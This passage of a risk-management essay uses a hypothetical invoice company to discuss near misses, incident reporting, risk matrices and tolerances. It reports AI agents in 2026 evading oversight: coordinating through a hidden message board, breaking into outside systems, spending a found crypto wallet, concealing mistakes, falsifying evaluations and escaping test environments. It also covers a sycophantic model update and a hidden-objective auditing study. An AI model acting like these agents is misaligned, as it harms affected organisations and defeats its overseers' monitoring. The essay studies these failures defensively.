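Developers also provide monitoring. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for business customers, describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns that the service can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

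### What near misses add

For rare harms, near misses usually carry more information than the absence of accidents, because they happen more often and show which safeguards failed.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency cooling water. The fuel was not damaged because the reactor was running at 9% of its power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the firm that designed the reactor warned colleagues in writing that operators elsewhere might repeat the mistake, but the warning did not reach the firm's other customers. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor designed by the same firm, made the same mistake at nearly full power. They left their relief valve open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

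A similar case occurred in aviation in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had an internal reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

People remember these two near misses because disasters followed, and many others lead to nothing. Nuclear regulators in the United States therefore do more than collect stories. In what they call precursor analysis, they take the failures that did happen as given and estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If cᵢ is that chance for near miss i, and T is the number of years observed, then

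estimated accidents per year = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ÷ T

The invoice company could do the same with two years of its own records.

| Near miss | Chance that it would have become a serious loss |
|---|---|
| The agent overwrote 40 suppliers' bank details, and a clerk noticed an hour before the payment run | 1 in 10 |
| The agent repeated a batch of payments after a restart, and the bank blocked it | 1 in 50 |
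| The agent agreed to a five-year contract by email, and the supplier phoned to check | 1 in 20 |

The chances add up to 0.17 expected serious losses over two years, which is 0.085 a year, or about one every 12 years. A record of two years without an accident would be much less informative, because by the rule of three it is compatible with up to 1.5 serious losses a year.

The three chances are judgements, so the resulting estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The estimate also leaves out any route to disaster that has not yet produced a near miss. More near-miss reports do not necessarily mean more danger, because reports also increase when staff become more willing to make them.

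### Getting staff to report

Describing a near miss is much easier than persuading colleagues that an imagined risk might happen, unless the employee caused the near miss or expects trouble for reporting it. After the TWA crash, the American authorities set up a confidential reporting system for aviation. NASA has run it since 1976, so the regulator that could punish people does not handle their reports. NASA removes the names, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

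*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a reporting channel that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, take longer. If the reviewers decide not to publish a case, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leadership.

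These deadlines mostly concern telling the public. A smaller company needs a deadline for replying to the employee who made the report, since people who get no answer may not report again. The invoice company could ask what happened, when, and what seemed odd, and have someone outside the accounts department answer within two working days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Reports help only if they can change a decision. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this behaviour could affect users' mental health and encourage emotional over-reliance.

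Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them formally flagged sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions with real users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions.

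The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because people often like flattery. A more flattering model may get higher approval ratings, so the problem could have raised the figure that OpenAI used to dismiss the warning. Training had a similar weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

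By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes.

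OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge, even in hindsight, whether it should have listened to them. A company that cancelled a launch at every vague doubt might release very little. A less drastic rule is to delay the launch for a few days while somebody tries to turn the doubt into a test. If a clerk at the invoice company thinks the updated agent's emails have become "oddly keen", staff could spend two days comparing 100 old replies with 100 new ones, which might show that the agent now accepts suppliers' first offers.

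### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI caught the sycophantic update within days, partly because ordinary users could see it. In 2026 its agents misbehaved more seriously in internal training and tests, where no customers were present to notice.

The worst incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server for software packages. These agents were meant to work separately. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the server down. The security team's repair also wiped the messages, and tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Within days, the agents rebuilt the message board, and they then broke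 into Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data.

The outage was a near miss, which OpenAI treated as a security fault in a server. According to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an earlier monitoring system for OpenAI's internal coding agents had caught every incident that staff reported, plus others they had missed, and had found no scheming or sabotage in real use. But OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

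OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The next escape suggests that stopping a run may be harder than detecting a problem. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relays a *Fortune* report that when an agent left its test environment on 20 September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the training until two and a half hours later.

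By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The table draws on that article and on *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Took data without permission | A model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it |
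| Spent money without permission | A model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that it had found, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned" |
| Invented information | A model made up earnings figures for a Californian county |
| Concealed mistakes | A model left notes telling itself to be transparent "only if asked" |
| Made files public | Agents told to use only local files uploaded them to public websites to share them |
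| Tried to falsify an evaluation | A model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings |

An accounts agent could do any of these, and several would look like good work to someone who checked only the final answer. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct and did not consistently flag how the model had obtained the data.

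### The Medicare portal

Warning of a breach can be slow to reach the organisation affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one such case from emails and texts released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

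OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

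The invoice company should check where such an email would arrive. If the agent's developer discovers a fault and writes to the accounts mailbox, the faulty agent will read the warning first. A named person needs to receive the developer's warnings at an address that the agent cannot access.

### Which incidents had somebody foreseen?

People had foreseen most of them in broad terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months before the break-in, has risk tiers for cyber offence and loss of control. Researchers have known for about a decade that AI systems cheat to earn higher scores, and OpenAI names this cheating as a main cause of the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, says that earlier models had already gone online for information that would help them in tests, though no hacking of an outside company was disclosed.

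A heading such as "loss of control" is so broad that almost any incident will seem to have been predicted. It is more useful to ask whether anybody had described the failure in enough detail to change a safeguard. In its account of the break-in, OpenAI mentions no earlier scenario in which agents in separate tests pooled their work through a shared server. Such a scenario would have given OpenAI a reason to monitor that server. OpenAI had a much more specific description of the sycophancy risk but had not turned it into a launch test.

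Written rules can have the same weakness. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a post from the viewpoint of an engineer who checks systems against their requirements, discusses a model that posted something externally after its user told it not to. Two of OpenAI's published rules for its models covered this, but the company's public incident report mentioned neither. An investigator who looks for the rule or register entry that should have prevented an incident can tell whether the organisation needs a new entry or has neglected an existing one.

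On this evidence, poor coverage and slow escalation caused at least as much trouble as failure to imagine the risks. However, most of the evidence comes from one company's disclosures, and incidents that fit no known category may be less likely to be noticed and published.

### What incident counts leave out

Published cases are a small selection. OpenAI's disclosures are voluntary, and Forlini notes that it can withhold cases. By 26 September, OpenAI had published fewer than 19 cases but had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. An analyst could count fewer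 than 19 incidents, more than 100 or tens of thousands, depending on the definition of an incident.

The largest figure comes from unnamed sources and is less alarming than it sounds. Mills reports that most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm, and that they include failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Companies also carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment in which it could not otherwise complete the task. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts, but that total would be a poor guide to how often the model tries to escape during ordinary work.

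Public databases have the opposite problem, because they include only what somebody chose to report. The opinion article *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is a rise of 55%, but nobody counts how many times people used AI each year. If use doubled, incidents per use fell by about 22%. The count could also have risen simply because more journalists covered AI.

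News coverage affects which events incident databases include, as well as how many. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards labels events from news articles. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), records a company's warning about future models as a hazard, although no harm had occurred. But if a firm's AI agent overpaid suppliers unnoticed for six months, the firm would probably recover what it could without telling journalists, and the monitor would miss the incident.

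These databases are still useful for identifying types of failure. One case of an agent spending from a wallet it had found is enough reason to ask which accounts the invoice agent could find. The company should estimate rates from its own records, where it can divide incidents by the number of invoices processed.

### Estimating how many incidents will be of a new type

The company's own log can also show roughly how often to expect surprises. Suppose it contains 200 incidents sorted into types, and 18 of them are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing, is

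chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ n₁ ÷ N

where n₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and N is the number of incidents. Here it gives 18 ÷ 200, or 9%.

This works because the next incident should behave much like one removed from the log. If the company removes each of the 200 incidents in turn, only the 18 that are alone in their type, or 9%, have no match among the other 199. The next incident should therefore have about a 9% chance of being of a new type. At that rate, there is about an 85% chance that at least one of the next 20 incidents will be of a new type.

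The estimate is rough even when its assumptions hold. If another ten types each appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 3% to 15%.

The estimate also assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones. A new version of the rented model can introduce many new types of incident at once, so the company should start a fresh count when the model changes. Connected incidents can distort the estimate too. If a single faulty update caused 60 of the 200 incidents, and the company counts those 60 as one incident of a type seen only once, it has 19 such types among 141 incidents and the estimate rises to about 13%.

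The choice of categories affects the estimate even more. If an analyst sorts all 200 incidents under seven broad headings, probably no heading will contain just one incident, and the estimate will be zero. Treating every small difference as a new type can raise it to 100%. The company should therefore fix its sorting rules before calculating anything, and have two people sort a sample separately to see whether they agree.

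Biased reporting usually makes the figure too low. If the reporting form has a menu of known problems, staff may not bother to report an odd event that isn't on it. The log then omits the incidents that would have been the only ones of their type.

Even a sound estimate does not measure how severe the new types of incident will be. The next new type might be an email in the wrong language or a contract that ruins the company. If ruinous contracts make up one in 100,000 incidents, they account for only 0.001 percentage points of the 9%. The estimate could therefore fall to 1% over several years while the company learned almost nothing about the risk of such a contract.

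## Ranking outlier risks beside salient ones and deciding what to do

The invoice company can't work on every entry in its risk register at once, so it must decide which risks get money and staff time first. Many organisations use a risk matrix for this. They score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, multiply the two scores, and start with the highest-scoring risk.

### How a matrix misranks

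Suppose the company uses these bands:

| Score | Likelihood per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $0.2 million |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $0.2 million to $2 million |
| 3 | 5% to 10% | $2 million to $20 million |
| 4 | 10% to 30% | $20 million to $200 million |
| 5 | Over 30% | Over $200 million |

The company has a 20% chance each year of losing $1 million to a fraudster posing as a supplier. This salient risk scores 4 × 2 = 8 (likelihood × impact). The company's underwriters estimate a 0.5% chance each year of losing $400 million to bulk misdirected payments, which scores 1 × 5 = 5. Going by these scores, the company would deal with the fraud first, although its expected loss is $0.2 million a year, compared with $2 million for the misdirected payments.

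The scores shrink the difference in severity between the two risks more than the difference in likelihood. The larger loss is 400 times the smaller one, but its severity score is only two and a half times as high. The fraud is 40 times as likely, but its likelihood score is only four times as high. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such scores only rank things, like places in a race. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another score gives a number with no clear meaning.

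The choice of bands can also change the ranking. On the scale in the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, a likelihood of 0.2% to 1% scores 2, and one of 5% to 25% scores 4. If the company adopted those bands, the misdirected payments would score 10 and overtake the fraud, which would stay at 8, even though neither risk had changed. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises research that found the same instability in the oil and gas industry. It also describes a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million, so a loss of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's Macondo blowout, would get the same severity score as one of $20 million.

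### Are matrices still worth using?

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices can do worse than random when severe risks are rare and frequent risks are mild, which is often the case in a register that mixes outliers with salient risks.

For example, suppose that frequency and severity each range from 0 to 1, that values above 0.5 count as "high", and that the two always add up to 0.75. A two-by-two matrix rates a risk with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 as medium because one value is high, and its true size is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The matrix rates a risk with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 as low because neither value is high, but its true size is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. Every "medium" risk in this example is smaller than every "low"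 one, so choosing between them at random would be better than following the matrix.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix ranked the real infections sensibly. Reversed rankings appeared only after the researchers added artificial cases that fitted the same pattern. The paper recommends using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

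Defenders of risk matrices mostly value them for helping people discuss and communicate risks. Talbot (2018), who accepts that matrices can mislead, writes that the discussion they provoke is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for quickly showing managers the most significant issues. These benefits are real, but the oil and gas researchers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

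Better labels may make risk matrices easier to understand. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people. Readers understood a matrix better when its labels rose as steeply as the quantities behind them, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, but a matrix did not always work better than a paragraph of text.

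The company could keep its matrix for workshops, as long as nobody discards a risk because of its colour. Hans Læssøe, a risk-management specialist, suggests using a matrix only for a quick first sorting, in which staff analyse the red risks further and "park" the green ones. This saves time on minor problems, but if the matrix colours every score of 5 or less green, staff would also park the risk of a $400 million loss.

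### Ranges instead of single figures

The expected loss of $2 million a year depends on a likelihood that nobody can defend to within a factor of ten. If the true likelihood is between 0.05% and 5%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $0.2 million to $20 million. The expected loss from misdirected payments equals that from the fraud at the bottom of this range and exceeds it everywhere else. The company can therefore rank misdirected payments above the fraud without settling on a likelihood, as long as it trusts the 0.05% lower bound and the $400 million loss estimate.

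An average can hide how wide the range is. If the company considers 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% equally believable, the average likelihood is 1.85% and the expected loss is $7.4 million, 90% of which comes from the highest estimate. Bates similarly argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates of AI catastrophe span several orders of magnitude. The average is still right for calculating expected loss, but the board should also see the three likelihoods behind it.

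A range doesn't show whether the experts have evidence or are guessing. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends also asking them how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong it is that the event won't. The two answers and the remaining ignorance add up to 1. If C is the support for the event and N is the support against it, the implied probability is C ÷ (C + N).

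Two underwriters could both say 0.5% and mean very different things:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter A | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Underwriter B | 0.0005 | 0.0995 | 0.9 | 0.5% |

Underwriter A claims to know the system thoroughly, so more research would add little. Underwriter B has very little evidence either way, so the company should probably pay for some tests before arguing about the budget.

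Lohn admits that the method can produce strange results. In one of his examples, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both are unsure about the rest, the combined support for catastrophe is 32%. If both assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, a standard rule for combining the answers gives about 4%. The company would therefore do better to ask the two questions and read the answers than to merge them into one number.

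### Severity first, and a separate budget

Expected loss treats a 20% chance of losing $1 million as equal to a 0.05% chance of losing $400 million. The company could pay the first loss out of petty savings elsewhere, but the second might bankrupt it. Krisper recommends a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year. For the fraud, the misdirected payments and the ruinous contracts that the underwriters also priced (0.1% a year, $1 billion), three points on the curve are:

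| Loss in a year | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 20.5% |
| $400 million | 0.6% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% |

The board can compare these figures with the largest loss the company could survive. If that loss is $300 million, the chance of ruin from these three risks is 0.6% a year, and reducing the fraud would not change that chance.

To take this further, the company screens by severity, putting every scenario that could cost more than $300 million on a separate list before anybody discusses likelihood. The British government's National Risk Register is similar, covering 89 risks that would have a substantial impact on the whole country, according to the UK Cabinet Office. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a national power outage as a low-likelihood but catastrophic risk.

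Even this approach can leave out unfamiliar risks. Under government guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials should describe each risk through a reasonable worst case, a "challenging yet plausible" version supported by evidence such as intelligence reports, data or historical precedent. This stops them from comparing the worst case of one risk with the best case of another. But a failure with no precedent or data will be hard to support with such evidence, so the company should also accept a test result or a traced chain of causes.

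The separate list needs its own budget. Otherwise the company has to weigh the misdirected payments every quarter against a fraud that cost it money last month, and it will usually fund the work on fraud instead. The company might reserve a tenth of its risk budget for the list. A fixed share also protects the work on fraud, because people can overspend on frightening outcomes. The Lloyd's Register Foundation (2017) uses the term "probability neglect" for cases where a strong emotional response leads people to invest too much in avoiding something very unlikely.

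### ALARP and robust decision making

After ranking the misdirected payments first, the company still has to decide how much to spend on them. Suppose it has three options. It can leave the agent as it is. It can spend $0.3 million a year on payment limits and independent checks, which would prevent 90% of the expected loss. Or it can spend $4 million a year on clerks to make the payments instead, which would remove the agent's risk entirely. The table adds the invented cost of each option to the expected loss that remains.

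| Option | Likelihood 0.05% | Likelihood 0.5% | Likelihood 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent as it is | $0.2m | $2m | $20m |
| Add limits and checks | $0.32m | $0.5m | $2.3m |
| Hire clerks | $4m | $4m | $4m |

British safety law gives one way to choose. Employers must reduce risks to people until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a test the Court of Appeal set in a 1949 coal mine case, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The employer must show that this is so. Misdirected payments endanger money more than lives, so the law would not normally apply, but the company can use the same reasoning.

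The limits and checks pass easily. They cost $0.3 million and, at a likelihood of 0.5%, remove $1.8 million of expected loss. Even at 0.05%, they cost only 1.7 times what they save, which is hardly gross disproportion. Replacing the limits with clerks would cost another $3.7 million. That is more than 18 times the remaining expected loss at 0.5%, so the company could reasonably refuse, but less than twice the remaining expected loss at 5%, where refusing would be much harder to defend. ALARP is therefore most useful when people roughly agree on the likelihood and have a list of precautions with prices.

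Robust decision making suits cases where they don't agree. Researchers at RAND developed it for long-term policy questions. Analysts test several plans against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them, rather than the best plan for one forecast. Across the three futures in the table, the limits and checks cost at most $0.12 million more than the cheapest option. Leaving the agent alone could cost $17.7 million more than the cheapest option, and hiring clerks could cost $3.8 million more.

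The analysts then look for futures in which the winning plan fails. If the likelihood of misdirected payments were 5% and the limits prevented only 10% of the loss instead of 90%, the company would be left with a yearly cost of $18.3 million, and clerks would be much cheaper. The company can check how well the limits work by planting errors in a test copy and counting how many they stop, whereas measuring the likelihood of misdirected payments would take centuries.

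### Tolerances in aviation and nuclear power

A company that has estimated a risk still has to decide how much is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators publish figures for this:

| Event | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Any one system failure that could cause a large airliner to crash | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| An accident at a British nuclear site that kills 100 or more people | Limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, with a target of 1 in 10 million |
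| Death of any one person outside a British nuclear site from an accident there | Limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, with a target of 1 in a million |

Regulators set the airliner figure to allow for the way small risks add up. They started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, and assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could cause a crash. One in a million, divided by ten and then by 100, is one in a billion. A company with fifty outlier risks could likewise divide the total risk it can accept among them.

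General-purpose AI has no agreed equivalent. Jensen (2024), in *Seven Attributes of RISK ASSESSMENT MATRIXES*, notes that nuclear power and aviation need accurate probabilities for their calculations. Engineers can get many of these by testing valves and pumps, but a model released last month has no comparable failure record. AI also has no obvious unit of use. A flight hour is much the same everywhere, whereas an AI agent could spend an hour sorting invoices or running a power station. Ziosi and colleagues add that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and that the science has no stable consensus. Developers have mostly relied instead on capability thresholds, which don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

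A strict tolerance is also useless without a realistic estimate of the risk. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the real risk was about 1 in 100 launches. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles with their crews.

### The dispute over speculative risks

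Price, a philosopher, argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In the simplest version of this rule, the company ignores any risk with an expected loss below a set amount, such as $50,000 a year. It could then ignore a $1 million loss if the annual likelihood was below 5%, but a $400 million loss only if the likelihood was below 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000.

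Price argues that society can work on both present and future AI risks, and that decisions about present AI systems affect later ones. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. He also thinks the two sides have different burdens of proof. He wants people who dismiss an AI catastrophe to meet a very high standard because the harm would be so great if they were wrong. Hospital emergency departments similarly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

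Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the numbers that such arguments rely on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can combine physics with records of small asteroids to estimate the chance of a large impact. They argue that forecasters can only guess at the chance of human extinction caused by AI, because there are no similar past events and no adequate theory.

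They add that people cannot tell from a good record on other questions whose guess to trust. By their calculation, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to distinguish a perfect forecaster from an otherwise equal one who never answers below 1%. Someone who habitually answers 1% when the true chance is one in a million could therefore have an excellent reputation. If the harm would be billions of deaths, even a 1% estimate could appear to justify halting AI development.

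Price responds that decision-makers often have to work with rough, unreliable expert estimates, and that doing nothing is also a decision. The estimates would have to be far too high for the risk to be acceptable by nuclear standards. In a 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction a 0.38% chance by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or five times the British limit for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people. Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, points out that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since people who cannot estimate the risk also cannot be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary.

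The critics' best response is that Price's rule gives too much weight to the claimed size of a harm. Without adding any evidence, a clerk can make a story ten times harder to ignore by raising its imagined loss from $400 million to $4 billion. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which somebody wins every argument by claiming an ever larger disaster. Price concedes that the rule then has to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and adds that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider those probabilities baseless, and relying on expertise only shifts the disagreement to who counts as an expert.

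An organisation can avoid part of this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy, where governments must justify restrictions to the people who bear them, and accept that forecasts may help companies. The invoice company can also check the size of a claimed loss against its bank balance and credit lines, but there is no similar check for a story about human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Englander agrees, but wants the policies to help if the risk is high too.

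The company's limits and checks nearly meet both conditions. A developer deciding whether to withhold a profitable model has no such cheap option, and the two sides would still disagree about that decision.

### A register entry for the payments risk

An entry for an outlier risk has to be useful to someone who has never heard the story behind it. The company's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
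|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent overwrites many suppliers' bank details in one run, for example by pairing suppliers with the wrong accounts while clearing a backlog. The next payments go to the wrong firms. Complaints reach a mailbox that the agent answers, so the error continues for up to a month. |
| Evidence | For: the agent once overwrote 40 suppliers' details, and a clerk noticed an hour before payment. Against: two years without a large loss, which is weak evidence. Unknown: whether the bank compares names with account numbers. |
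| Range | Likelihood 0.05% to 5% a year. Loss up to $400 million. Expected loss $0.2 million to $20 million a year. |
| Owner | The finance director, with the head of procurement as deputy. |
| Warning sign | More than five changes of bank details in a run, or twice the usual number of complaints about missing payments in a week. |
| Action trigger | Either warning sign stops all payments to recently changed accounts until a person has phoned the suppliers. Nobody has to approve the stop. |
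| Review date | 1 March 2027, and before any new version of the model goes live. |

The owner is responsible for getting the evidence listed in the evidence field. One call to the bank might settle the unknown point and narrow the range more than another workshop would. The company sets the action trigger in advance because, when a warning comes, suppliers will be waiting for money and the finance director will have good reasons to assume a false alarm. Somebody outside accounts should count the complaints, since the agent answers the mailbox that receives them.

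In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) propose replacing intuitive likelihood and impact scores with 64 observable factors that staff can check, such as how much autonomy a system has and how heavily the organisation depends on a vendor. This would make entries easier to audit. But someone must still decide how to weight each factor, and a factor will not help staff identify an unusual failure unless someone has linked the two.

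### Measures that work without a forecast

Pickering suggests in *Risk matrices* that organisations may make better decisions by shifting effort from assessing risks to controlling them. This is good advice for outlier risks, because several precautions work even if the organisation never agrees on a likelihood.

Spending limits reduce the size of the loss. Suppose the company pays its $400 million of monthly invoices in 20 daily batches of about $20 million each. It could hold each batch until a person has confirmed that a sample of the previous day's payments reached the right suppliers, which would limit most errors to one batch. At a likelihood of 5%, the expected loss would fall from $20 million a year to $1 million. The likelihood would be as uncertain as before, but being wrong about it would cost the company far less.

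The limit has to work automatically. Murphy and Matthews cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in about an hour when a flawed algorithm bought shares by mistake, too fast for a monthly review to stop it. The limit should also sit outside the agent's control, ideally at the bank. It should apply to the total paid to each supplier, because the agent that advised suppliers to split their invoices got around a limit on single payments.

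A staged release limits how much work a new model can spoil. The company could give each new version 1% of its invoices for two weeks, about 1,000 invoices worth $2 million in total, before giving it more. The developer can also offer a new model to a few customers first. A staged release catches faults that appear quickly, but it will miss one that appears only at the end of the financial year.

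To make errors reversible, the company can save a copy of the supplier records before every run and hold payments to recently changed accounts for two days. Suppliers will dislike the delay, but it costs the company little and gives staff time to cancel a payment before the money leaves. Actions that cannot be undone deserve the strictest limits. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

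Independent confirmation means checking with someone who does not rely on the agent for information. For example, an employee can phone the supplier on a number the company had before the change request arrived. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute because it might misread the request in the same way. For contracts, the company can tell its suppliers in writing that no agreement above $50,000 is valid without a director's signature. This would protect against both the slow drift between two agents and a sudden mistake, without the company needing to know which was more likely.

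## Checking whether the process finds what it should

Spending limits and staged releases can contain failures that nobody predicted, but the company still needs to know how well its search for risks works. If a quarterly review adds no risks to the register, there may be none left to find, or the reviewers may not have looked hard enough.

Suppose that, before the review, there is a chance h that a serious hazard is missing from the register, and that the review would find such a hazard with probability d. If the review finds nothing, the chance that a hazard is still missing is

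h × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − h × d)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the register is missing a hazard. If the review would find a missing hazard 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 17%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%, and the board has learned almost nothing. The register doesn't show which kind of review took place.

A lack of alerts can mean that the filter meant to raise them isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the eleven-month gap, and revised an earlier risk rating for the worse once it disclosed the gap.

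### Planting faults for the searchers to find

One way to estimate d is to plant a fault and check whether the searchers find it. This tests what developers' methods can find, while SaferAI based its near-zero scores for unknown risks on what developers promise.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test, which they called an auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even when users would not want it. Some training documents described invented flaws in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and the model began adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

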